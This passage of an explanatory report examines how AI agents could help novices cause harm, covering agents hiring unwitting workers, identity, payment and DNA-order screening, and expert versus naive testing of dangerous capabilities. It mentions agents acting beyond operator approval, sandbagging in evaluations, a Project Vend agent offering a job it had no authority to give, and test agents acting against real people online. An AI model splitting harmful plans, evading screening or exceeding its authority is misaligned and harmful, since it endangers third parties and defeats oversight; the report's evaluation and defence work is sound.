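Mehta and Deshkumar sorted suspicious posts into six categories, including bulk creation of accounts, impersonation in job interviews and paid social media activity. The categories contain 35 posts, but the paper's test of screening rules counts 51, so between 12 and 17 per cent of the posts looked abusive. Earlier research that they cite put the share at about 30 per cent on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site where people hire other people. Abusive jobs therefore predate the new site, which does not appear to have a higher share of them.

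A program can now post the jobs and process the results without anyone's attention. Mehta and Deshkumar report direct evidence of people misusing the site, but only suggestive evidence of agents doing things their operators had not approved. They could not see whether any worker carried out an abusive job, and many of these jobs were probably never done, since so few places were filled. The often-quoted median price of $25 per worker covers all posts, including harmless ones.

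No public case appears to show an agent buying dangerous materials for its operator, or hiring a person who unknowingly did part of a physical attack. Such a case could have gone unnoticed, because the sites where agents hire people are less than a year old and researchers cannot see private messages. The evidence that agents could provide hired labour comes from lawful shops and job advertisements, so a threat model should treat it as something agents could plausibly provide, not as an established part of attacks.

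### The worker who sees only one part

An automated system on RentAHuman posted several jobs asking workers to phone a public library and report its opening hours. Nothing suggests a bad purpose, and a map company might want the same information. But a worker making the same kind of call about another building would have no way of knowing how the answer would be used. If an operator's agent divided a harmful plan into jobs like these, each worker could do a harmless task without seeing the plan.

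Workers can look for warning signs in the job itself, such as a request for secrecy, pay far above the usual rate, or an instruction to use their own name or accounts for somebody else's benefit. They can also ask what the job is for, though the answer may be false. They have poorer information about the requester. In February, 300 of the 303 posts on RentAHuman labelled the requester as human, including all 99 that had come through software connections, and one account appeared under three different names. By contrast, 30.9 per cent of the jobs in YeckehZaare's study asked workers to prove their own identity.

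The platform can see more, since it knows which account posted which jobs. The company that runs the AI model may see the most, because an agent that works out the parts of a plan leaves the plan in its records, where the company's monitoring could find it, whereas a human organiser can keep it in their head. The company wouldn't have these records if the operator ran an open model on their own computer.

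How well a plan can be divided also depends on the skill each part needs. A courier probably won't understand what is in a parcel. Laboratory work needs someone like a trained biologist, whose knowledge might also let them recognise the work as dangerous. Hired labour may therefore help novices with errands well before it helps with the skilled laboratory steps that defeat most of them.

Criminals recruited unwitting couriers long before there were AI agents, so the law already has rules for workers who unknowingly help with a crime, although these rules vary between countries. In common-law systems, someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is generally as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. The worker usually isn't guilty of a serious offence without knowledge or intent, but courts may treat someone who deliberately ignored obvious signs as having known. A few offences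 require no knowledge, and a careless worker might have to pay damages.

An agent cannot pay damages or go to prison, so somebody else has to answer for what it does. An operator who asked for the harm is clearly responsible, because the agent is then a tool. Responsibility is less clear if the operator set a lawful goal and the agent hired somebody for a harmful step on its own initiative. Intent would be hard to prove, so the case might depend on whether a reasonable person would have supervised the agent more closely. In a 2024 civil case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a customer, which suggests that companies will find it hard to disown what their systems tell people.

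In a mild example from Project Vend, an employee reported thefts and the agent tried to recruit them as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The agent withdrew the offer after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anybody. At Andon Market the legal employer is Andon Labs, so workers know whom to hold responsible. On a jobs site with unverified labels, a worker who is harmed or unknowingly causes harm may not be able to find out who requested the work.

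Platforms that only host other people's posts often have some legal protection. In the European Union they can lose it if they know that a post is illegal and fail to remove it. This gives them a reason to act on reports, but less reason to look for abuse themselves.

### Where a seller or platform can refuse

A purchase fails if any stage fails, so one strict check can matter more than an agent's skill at everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the buyer has a 20 per cent chance of passing the identity check, delivery works half the time, and the agent completes each of the other four stages 95 per cent of the time. The purchase then succeeds about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.2 × 0.5). An agent that never failed at those four stages would raise this only to 10 per cent, while an identity check that let the buyer through half as often would lower it to 4 per cent.

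Sellers of most goods don't check the buyer, and nobody would want a printer to investigate every customer who orders leaflets. Checks make sense where the product is dangerous or the service moves money.

**Customer identity checks.** Banks and many other financial companies are legally required to verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer". The checks stop people who cannot show a valid identity or whose names are on a list of people the company may not serve. They also leave a record that investigators can follow, which may deter some people who could pass the checks. An agent can submit an honest operator's details, so the checks need not prevent lawful delegation.

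The main limit of these checks is that they establish who a customer is, not what the customer intends, so a person with no criminal record passes whatever their plans. A check made when an account is opened also doesn't help if a thief later takes over the account, as happened to the AI customers whose access keys criminals stole. Righetti and colleagues want developers of powerful biological AI models to make similar checks and give access only to verified users. They see this as more durable than removing dangerous material from a model's training data, since a coding agent can help a user put it back.

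Some payment controls protect the operator who pays but not an attacker's victims. In Project Vend, a member of staff approved each purchase, which would have caught a foolish order of metal cubes. An agent's other requests for approval have the same limit. Banks and card companies watch for unusual payments regardless of who approved them, and can block a payment or freeze an account. They are good at noticing stolen cards, but a $10 payment for a phone call looks ordinary whatever the purpose of the call, so a bank may not flag it.

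Payment companies are building schemes for purchases by agents. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a way for an agent to pay with a digital stand-in for its user's card, within limits the user has set. Google followed in September with its Agent Payments Protocol, in which the customer signs a digital record of what the agent may buy. The seller and the bank can use the record to confirm that the customer gave permission and, in a dispute, to check the purchase against it. These schemes help establish whose agent made a purchase and whether it exceeded its instructions, but a seller can't tell from them whether the instructions were lawful.

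RentAHuman holds a requester's payment in escrow until the job is complete. This should protect workers from requesters who do not pay, but it did not protect Mehta and Deshkumar's researcher, because the requester got the work before accepting the application. Escrow also does not protect third parties whom the job might harm.

**Screening of job posts.** Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for flagging posts with warning signs, such as requests to create accounts in bulk, and applied them to the 303 posts. The rules flagged 52, only one of which was harmless. But the researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same posts, so the rules would probably miss more harmful posts in a new sample.

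YeckehZaare's study suggests how much keyword screening can miss. Keyword rules searched job posts for requests for proof of identity, and human coders read the same posts without seeing the rules' results. The rules caught only 10.4 per cent of the posts the coders identified. Detecting abuse is a different task, but there too a job's wording can vary far more than a list of keywords allows. Even a perfect reader would pass a post that is harmless in itself, such as a request for a library's opening hours, so screening can't solve the problem of a plan divided into harmless-looking tasks.

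**Screening of DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who is ordering it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. Screening works the same way whether an expert, a novice or an agent places the order, and it does not depend on the safeguards of any AI model involved. It is likely to work best against an operator who orders something already known to be dangerous.

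Screening by similarity is weaker against sequences that do not closely resemble anything on the list, and biological AI models can produce functional sequences of that kind. Righetti and colleagues suggest using AI to identify designs that present systems miss. They also want governments to make screening mandatory, since voluntary screening protects only where suppliers choose to do it. When an order matches the list, the supplier still has to judge whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it, because vaccine researchers, for example, have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses.

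Righetti and colleagues also ask for oversight of cloud laboratories. These run experiments on automated equipment for customers who may never visit, so an agent could use them to get physical work done without hiring a person. Researchers have already used language models to plan and run experiments on laboratory robots, in one case growing cells with results comparable to manual work. The staff of a cloud laboratory can examine a whole experiment before accepting it, whereas a worker hired through a jobs site may see only one errand. The protection this gives depends on whether someone with the right knowledge reviews each request, and a laboratory that accepts orders from software at any hour will be tempted to have software do the review too.

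## Naive instructions or expert elicitation in agent tests

Sellers, banks and laboratories encounter an agent only when it sends them a request. The developer can test the model before release and decide which safeguards it needs, but the test results depend partly on who writes the agent's instructions.

In expert elicitation, skilled testers try to find the most that the model can do. They choose the agent's tools, write detailed prompts, allow many attempts and step in when the agent gets stuck. With naive instructions, testers give the agent the short, non-technical request that someone without training in the field would write, then let it work without help to see what that person would achieve with it.

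Suppose a hosting company tests how well an agent moves websites. The agent moves 95 of 100 test sites correctly when the company's engineers direct it, and 70 when it is given a shop owner's one-sentence request. The company would use the first result to decide how much work its staff could hand to agents, while the shop owner would want to know the second before trying the agent herself.

The difference has no standard name, so call it the operator gap:

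operator gap = success under expert elicitation − success under naive instructions, on the same tasks

The operator gap here is 25 percentage points. If an operator's own understanding matters less than it used to, the gap should be shrinking as agents improve.

### The rules for testers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, testers try to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model. They use its strongest settings, the best scaffolding available and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it, testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might.

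Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any one round of tests as a lower bound, because people keep finding better prompts and scaffolding after a model's release. A model might also perform worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI wants its testers to overcome the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities.

OpenAI kept the lower-bound rule in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. It adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. OpenAI (2026) called the older policy the foundation of its approach when it announced the document.

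Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Developers could base that argument on tests with experts or with novices, but outsiders cannot know in advance which kind they will use.

The UK AI Security Institute has used both approaches, running automated agent tests itself and commissioning RAND's chatbot trial.

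### Thresholds defined by a novice

Companies often define a dangerous capability by what it would let a particular kind of person do. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. Models at either level need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

| Threshold | Who operates the model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
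| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the whole job with equipment |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Someone who gives only a high-level goal, or nobody |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist |

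The novices in these definitions know more than complete beginners, which is sensible because people with a working grasp of a task seem to get most of the benefit of an agent. A test with office workers who last studied science at school would therefore underestimate what these novices could do.

OpenAI's rule that testers use the best available scaffolding fits awkwardly with its novice threshold. The company wants to measure what the attacker in its threat model could get from the AI model, but an attacker with only a basic technical background could not build scaffolding nearly that good. The rule makes sense only if novices can get good scaffolding from someone else, which may well be true, though OpenAI does not say so.

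The Critical threshold for cybersecurity comes closest to a test with naive instructions, because a model can meet it by attacking well-defended targets with new strategies when the operator supplies only a goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on its own tests and experts' assessments, it could no longer rule out critical capabilities in its Astra model. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. It said that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A novice could give Astra a goal, but somebody would still have to provide the right tools.

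### Amazon's test of Nova 2.0 Lite

A model reaches Amazon's critical threshold for cybersecurity if it enables a non-expert to discover and exploit high-value flaws beyond what existing public tools and research allow. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checked that model against this threshold.

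Amazon first ran automated tests, in which Nova 2.0 Lite scored above 85 per cent on two general tests of security knowledge and improved on its predecessors in a set of 40 CTF challenges, mainly on the easy ones. Amazon's researchers read the records and found that the model did better with structured guidance. It solved one network traffic challenge only after people guided it through the analysis. It also tended to find flaws without turning them into working attacks.

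Expert security testers then connected the model to an agent they had built and tried it on practice networks run by Hack The Box, including private challenges with no published solutions. The agent first worked alone, then with extra context from the testers where it had failed, and finally alongside them. The testers found only a marginal improvement, within 10 per cent of a human baseline, in testing the security of cloud systems. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the model would not enable "moderately skilled actors" to find and exploit new high-value flaws.

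Amazon's threshold concerns non-experts, but its testers were experts and its conclusion concerns moderately skilled people. In one respect this mismatch doesn't matter. If experts who tried hard cannot find high-value flaws with the model, less skilled people using the same agent almost certainly can't either.

The comparison with a human baseline is harder to apply to non-experts. Krishna and colleagues do not say who set the baseline. If professionals set it, a model that barely improves on their performance might still help a beginner a great deal, as a mediocre agent did in the hypothetical ten-step attack. A test that measured only how much the agent helped the expert would have missed that benefit.

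The conclusion also refers to "novel" flaws, but the threshold does not use that word. Novices mostly exploit flaws that are already public, and an agent that exploited those flaws well for them could be dangerous without discovering any. The word may add nothing, since a discovered flaw is usually new.

Amazon's conclusion is probably still correct for this model, given how often the model failed to build a working attack. But the company could have tested its threshold directly by adding a fourth phase in which non-experts used the same agent.

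Amazon did involve many more people when it tested whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold there again concerns a non-expert, and an outside company, Nemesys Insights, ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below the overall threshold but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with additional filters and monitoring. Its automated tests in this area covered only biology and chemistry, so they could not have revealed the problem.

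METR reviewed a different part of the evaluation, on whether the model could automate AI research. It relied mainly on Amazon's results, along with other information from Amazon that helped it rule out severe under-elicitation, where testers get far less out of a model than it can do. Under-elicitation is a valid concern when evaluators want to measure the most a model can do. Tests of what novices can do have an additional source of error, because testers may help the model in ways a novice could not.

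### How expert elicitation prevents underestimates

Results on InterCode-CTF, an old benchmark of 100 high-school-level hacking challenges, show how far a poor set-up can understate a model's ability. In early 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of the 81 challenges it tried, and a later team solved 72 of 100 with a more elaborate agent. That December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024), from Palisade Research, reported that an agent using well-known methods had solved 81 of 85, or 95 per cent. The agent wrote out its reasoning before each command, made a plan, had common tools already installed and got up to five attempts per challenge.

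These percentages exaggerate the effect of the set-up. DeepMind tested a different model, and Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 challenges, most of which needed web pages that were no longer available. If the later team had solved none of those 15, its 72 successes would be 85 per cent of the remaining challenges. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without trying to solve the challenges, it got nine right.

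Their own results for a single model give a fairer comparison. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 challenges with the original, simpler set-up and one attempt, and 43 with ten attempts. With the improved set-up and up to five attempts, it solved 79 when it did all the reasoning, planning and acting. The same model therefore solved about three times as many challenges. A developer that had tested only the original set-up with one attempt would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with the model.

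Companies have made such mistakes in their own safety tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated the models' abilities was low. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), which includes this review, also records that one round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. The company then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles about every six months.

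Another argument for expert elicitation is that novice results go out of date quickly, as Sperisen and colleagues showed with their re-test for RAND. Commercial agents now have built-in techniques that Turtayev and colleagues had to add by hand, such as planning and a full record of earlier commands. An expert's score can therefore be a better guide to what novices will soon achieve than a novice's score from the same time.

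An expert can also share a good set-up with novices, which a test with a bare model doesn't account for. Public registries already host tens of thousands of packages of ready-made instructions that users can add to their agents. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier expects people to share capable models the way script kiddies shared hacking tools.

The consequences of error also differ. A company that overestimates a model's abilities may impose unnecessary safeguards and annoy honest customers, while one that underestimates them may release a dangerous model it cannot recall, especially if it publishes the weights. OpenAI's policy concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which justifies considerable caution.

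Finally, some models are released only to experts. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Results from skilled researchers are the right evidence about a product for such users, but they don't show what an untrained thief with a stolen login could do with it, though the thief would probably need far fewer exploits.

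### What an expert's score leaves out

Naive instructions match the threat model when the concern is novices. An expert's prompt supplies information that agents cannot work out, such as which of several targets to pursue or what the result should look like. In Wiz and Irregular's test, agents found fewer flaws, at a higher cost, when testers stopped telling them which site to attack. A score under expert elicitation is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent performs when its instructions leave such information out.

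Tests with naive instructions also show how many people can use a capability. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 novices and ten experts each attempt an attack with the same agent. If 1 per cent of the novices and 60 per cent of the experts succeed, novices carry out ten successful attacks and experts carry out six.

The uplift differs even more. If half the experts would have succeeded without AI and almost none of the novices would have, the agent has added one attack by an expert and ten by novices. The expert's attack would have to do ten times as much damage as the average novice's to match the novices' combined harm, which could easily happen.

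Suppose a new model keeps the experts' success rate at 60 per cent but raises the novices' rate from 1 to 10 per cent. Successful attacks would rise from 16 to 106, but a company that tests only with experts would record no change.

How much this matters to a company depends on which harms its policy covers. OpenAI's 2026 framework counts an incident as severe if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in losses. A hundred break-ins at online shops would fall far short of that. But OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity also covers models that let attackers carry out many more attacks of existing kinds, and the number of attacks depends partly on how many people can carry them out.

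If an agent fails in all 100 runs with naive instructions, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. This estimate uses a common shortcut, which divides 3 by the number of runs to get the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Among 1,000 novices, a 3 per cent rate would mean 30 successful attacks, so zero successes in 100 runs is not reassuring. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs without a success, which is feasible for an agent working alone on a short task but not with human participants.

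### Measuring the operator gap

Experts have several advantages that contribute to the operator gap, and understanding the task is only one of them. Testers can separate these advantages by starting with a novice's request and adding one kind of help at a time. All the rates below are invented.

| What the testers add, in order | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' own words, ordinary account, one attempt | 5% | |
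| Safeguards off | 12% | 7 points |
| Up to five attempts | 22% | 10 points |
| An expert's tools and standing instructions | 45% | 23 points |
| A fixed hint about the method | 52% | 7 points |
| An expert directing the agent throughout | 60% | 8 points |

Only the last 15 points of the 55-point gap require the operator to understand the task or find someone who does. A novice can avoid the safeguards by using an open model of similar ability, get more attempts by being patient, and download an expert's set-up. A threat model for a determined novice with good connections should use 45 per cent, and one for a curious teenager with an ordinary account should use 5 per cent.

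The gain from each row depends on the order of the rows. With an expert's tools, the agent might succeed so often on its first attempt that further attempts add little. To attribute the gap properly, testers have to try several orders, which multiplies the number of runs.

The naive instructions have to come from real novices. Researchers who imitate a novice, as RAND's did, know too much about the task, and some of that knowledge will get into their instructions. Testers could instead describe an outcome to people with no training, without revealing the method, and save the requests these people make to an agent in their own words. Records of real use, such as the chat logs from the William & Mary competition, are another source.

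Responsible researchers would not ask volunteers to request a real attack, so the tasks have to be harmless substitutes. The position paper *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers this problem, and a public review on PREreview counts a formal framework for validating such substitutes among the paper's main contributions. A substitute is valid if success at it predicts success at the dangerous task. Testers can check this only indirectly, for example by asking specialists whether both tasks need the same skills.

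Testers can decide in advance how much help to give an agent. Cybench, the set of 40 challenges that Amazon used, breaks challenges into smaller questions that lead towards the solution. A tester can run an agent with and without these questions and measure the difference. Amazon reported its gain over earlier models in this guided mode, so the gain is a poor measure of what a novice would achieve, since a novice would not know which questions to ask.

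Testers need a rule for responding when a process hangs or the agent asks a question. They could give every question the same answer, such as telling the agent to do what it thinks best, because many novices would say that. A few fixed answers like this would be more realistic than silence and would keep the testers' expertise out of the result. Testers should also count their interventions.

Testers need results with safeguards on and off. The difference shows the developer how much its safeguards protect against novices, but not how much they protect against people skilled at bypassing them.

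**Repeated runs.** The same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time with identical settings, as Turtayev and colleagues found. Testers should therefore repeat each run, but many repetitions of a few people's requests reveal less than they appear to. If one novice's request is badly worded, all the runs that use it will suffer. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula that uses the total number of runs N, the number of runs per request m, and a figure ρ between 0 and 1 for how alike the results from one request are:

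effective number of runs = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ between runs of the same request is 0.3, a test with 1,000 runs is equivalent to about 150 independent runs when it uses requests from 50 novices, run 20 times each. It is equivalent to about 455 when it uses requests from 200 novices, run five times each. Collecting requests from more people is therefore a better use of money than rerunning existing ones.

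Testers must also decide what counts as success. If an agent gets five attempts at a task, counting the task as solved if any one works is fair only when the novice would recognise which attempt worked.

### A benchmark built around script kiddies

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues chose eight offensive tasks that a script kiddie might realistically attempt with few resources. They had experts confirm that the steps of each task were feasible, then tested ten models from four families. Most of the models produced complete, working code, and the code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini needed the least further work. The models rarely refused when the requests came one step at a time.

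The researchers then recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the tasks. Some worked with AI-generated code and the others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, one group or the other would still do better in at least seven tasks about 7 per cent of the time, so this count alone is only suggestive.

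A second analysis compared the groups task by task. It estimated a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it, where 50 per cent means no difference. The interval, 46 to 72 per cent, includes 50, which Che and colleagues plausibly attribute to having only eight tasks. Overall, the evidence favours a modest benefit from mid-2025 models.

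Weaker participants seemed to gain most from the code. Among people who attempted tasks both with and without it, those below the 60th percentile closed on average 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. But if the researchers ranked people by their results without the code, part of this gain could have other causes, because some of those near the bottom were having a bad day and would have improved anyway. A group that attempted tasks twice without the code would show how much improvement to expect from chance and practice.

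This benchmark is closer to a novice's situation than most capability tests, but the researchers divided each task into steps, which experts checked. A novice who doesn't know the steps can't ask for them one by one. The participants also received code and had to use it themselves instead of handing the job to an agent. To measure the operator gap on these tasks, researchers would give an agent each undivided task in novices' own words, and also have experts direct the same agent.

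### Reporting both scores

The two practices measure different things, so developers could publish both scores. Vaccaro and colleagues propose something similar, asking researchers to test people and AI both separately and together. They think safety research relies too heavily on static benchmarks, outside annotators and specialists' attempts to make models misbehave.

Scores from both expert and novice prompts would be more useful to a developer than either score alone. If an agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time for experts and 2 per cent for novices, safeguards against skilled attackers are urgent, and the developer should watch for anyone sharing a good set-up. If the rates are 60 and 50 per cent, almost anyone with access can already use the capability. If novices ever do better than experts, the testers have elicited the capability badly, perhaps by giving the agent so many instructions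 that they steered it away from a method that would have worked.

The main danger is that a developer would use a low naive score to justify releasing a model that proved dangerous in expert testing. The naive score might be accurate when measured but wrong three months later, after somebody publishes better scaffolding. OpenAI's view of one-time results as a lower bound applies even more strongly to naive results, because novices benefit from improvements in other people's set-ups as well as in the product itself. A sensible rule would be to use the expert score to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and the naive score to help decide how soon it needs them and whether to prepare for a few capable attackers or thousands of clumsy ones.

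These two scores still leave out the novice who uses an expert's set-up, whose success rate was 45 per cent in the invented table. That operator is closer to the script kiddie than either extreme is. Testers would need only a third set of runs, pairing the saved novice requests with the developer's best agent, and it would cost little more than the other two. If developers add only one new test, it should probably be this one, since it applies directly to thresholds like Amazon's.

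Cost is a weak objection to testing agents with novices' requests in cybersecurity, because agents are cheap to run. Recruiting novices to write the requests costs more, but testers can reuse them with each new model and compare the results over time. Testers would need to update the requests occasionally as people learn how to instruct agents. The objection is much stronger in biology, because a novice's success in the laboratory depends on manual work that saved requests can't reproduce, and a trial takes months.

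Developers might also hesitate to publish the gap in detail, because attackers could use a list of which kinds of help raise success the most. They could publish the scores and give the breakdown only to government institutes and outside reviewers.

OpenAI has a chance to adopt some of this. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework* as Astra approached the Critical threshold. The new version could specify, for each threshold, who the operator is, what tools that person has and who plays the operator in tests. For the threshold that requires only a high-level goal, OpenAI could give Astra the same goal, in the same words, once with its researchers' tools and once with an ordinary customer's.

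## Which capabilities and safeguards matter when the agent does the work

A test is useful only if it measures something an attack depends on, whoever writes the instructions. A chatbot has to explain a task clearly, while an agent has to keep working until the task is done. Developers test models for both abilities, but a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the other.

### Knowledge scores and execution scores

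*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) compared Nova Premier, Amazon's strongest model of mid-2025, with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier did clearly better on public question sets testing knowledge of computer security, but its average success on 40 practical CTF challenges was the same. In several challenges it identified the flaw and outlined a sound plan, but stopped before producing anything that worked.

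The model's safeguards were on during these tests. A content filter blocked the final step of one challenge, and the researchers suspect that safety training explains some of the other failures. They also scored only one response per challenge. The flat result therefore reflects the safeguards as well as the limits of the model's ability, and an operator who got past the safeguards or kept retrying might have done better.

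Amazon's newer Nova 2.0 Lite showed the opposite pattern. It roughly matched the earlier models on security knowledge, but Krishna and colleagues report a 7.5 per cent gain over Nova Pro on the 40 challenges. If they mean percentage points, it solved three more challenges. A gain that small could be luck.

An alarming score on a knowledge test can also be a poor predictor of how much a model helps novices in practice. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 per cent, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent. Yet novices in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models finished the core tasks no more often with leading chatbots than without them.

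Explanations still matter where a person has to do the work by hand. Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reflects this, since it concerns "expert-level, interactive instruction" that enables a non-expert. But an agent that designed an experiment and ordered it from an automated laboratory would give its operator no instruction, so the threshold's wording would not clearly cover it.

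### Capabilities that gain and lose weight

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described agents that lost track of their progress and could not recover from simple errors without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Ten months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results showing that this description is out of date for the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in.

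GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The agents received only an objective and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

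AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The objective named exactly what the agent had to obtain, which a novice would not know how to specify. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

| Capability | Weight when an agent does the work | Closest existing test | What the test leaves out |
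|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on long tasks | More | Zero Energy | Defenders who respond |
| Recovery from errors | More | Studies of software engineering runs after a first mistake | Attacks |
| Filling gaps in instructions | More | Ji and colleagues' 32 wordings of each task | Attacks |
| Checking its own work | More | Smyth and colleagues' file reviews | Results that only a defender or a laboratory can see |
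| Setting up its own tools | More | Zero Energy | Getting the agent itself running |
| Buying goods and services | More | AISI's tests of opening accounts and obtaining computing power | Real sellers and banks |
| Answering expert questions | Less | Multiple-choice question sets | Whether anyone can act on the answer |
| Explaining a method | Less for computer work, about the same for laboratory work | Troubleshooting tests and chatbot trials | Work that an agent does itself |

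**Reliability.** Many tests measure a model's best attempt rather than how consistently it succeeds. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a Meta model, counted a challenge as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of ten tries. By that measure, an agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would solve 97 per cent of such challenges, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would solve practically all of them. The two would score almost the same, but an operator who gets one chance at a well-defended victim would do much better with the second.

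Testers could report how many of the ten tries succeeded, which would require no extra runs. The AI institutes of the UK, the EU and Australia also ran ten attempts per task in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), and used a statistical model to estimate the uncertainty in the results. Even after 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy could be as low as about 78 per cent.

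**Recovery from errors.** A test could measure recovery by breaking something halfway through a task and counting how many runs still finish. According to NDTV, agents in the NorForge campaign found no weakness in one large company's main application, so they looked for related systems and got into one after hours of trial and error. A novice would probably have given up before getting in.

**An agent's ability to check its own work** can help a novice more than extra skill. In the invented example where 69 per cent of reported successes were real, raising the agent's success rate from 40 to 60 per cent would increase that share to 83 per cent. Reducing the share of failures it reports as successes from 30 to 3 per cent would instead raise it to 96 per cent.

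**Setting up tools.** *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) says such agents might run extra copies of themselves and improve their own scaffolding. If agents become good at this, novices will depend less on experts to set up their tools, and the operator gap should shrink. Tests that install every tool in advance would not detect this change.

Agents' ability to buy goods and services may become harder to test. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to match what a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest evaluations and tightened internet access. Zero Energy ran with no internet connection. The precaution is sensible, but an offline test can't show whether an agent would look something up, rent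 a server or hire somebody.

### Anthropic's review of 832 banned accounts

Security teams have usually judged attackers by their skill, tools and the number of techniques they use. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that these signals no longer work well. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact.

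Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used AI for about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled for about 20. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. Whether someone used a chat window or an agent made no significant difference either, and 80 per cent had used Claude Code.

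The tasks people gave the model were a better signal. Most people used it to prepare, including 560 who used it to write malicious software. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise.

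These results seem to conflict with Cisco Talos's finding that an attacker's skill largely determines what they achieve with AI, but they do not show that skill has stopped affecting results. The risk score measures how worrying an account is, so a novice who asks for a great deal and gets little of it to work could still score highly. The 832 accounts were also ones Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail, so they may cover a narrower range of skill than attackers in general, which would weaken the correlation. The review is still good evidence that a company can no longer rank accounts by apparent skill.

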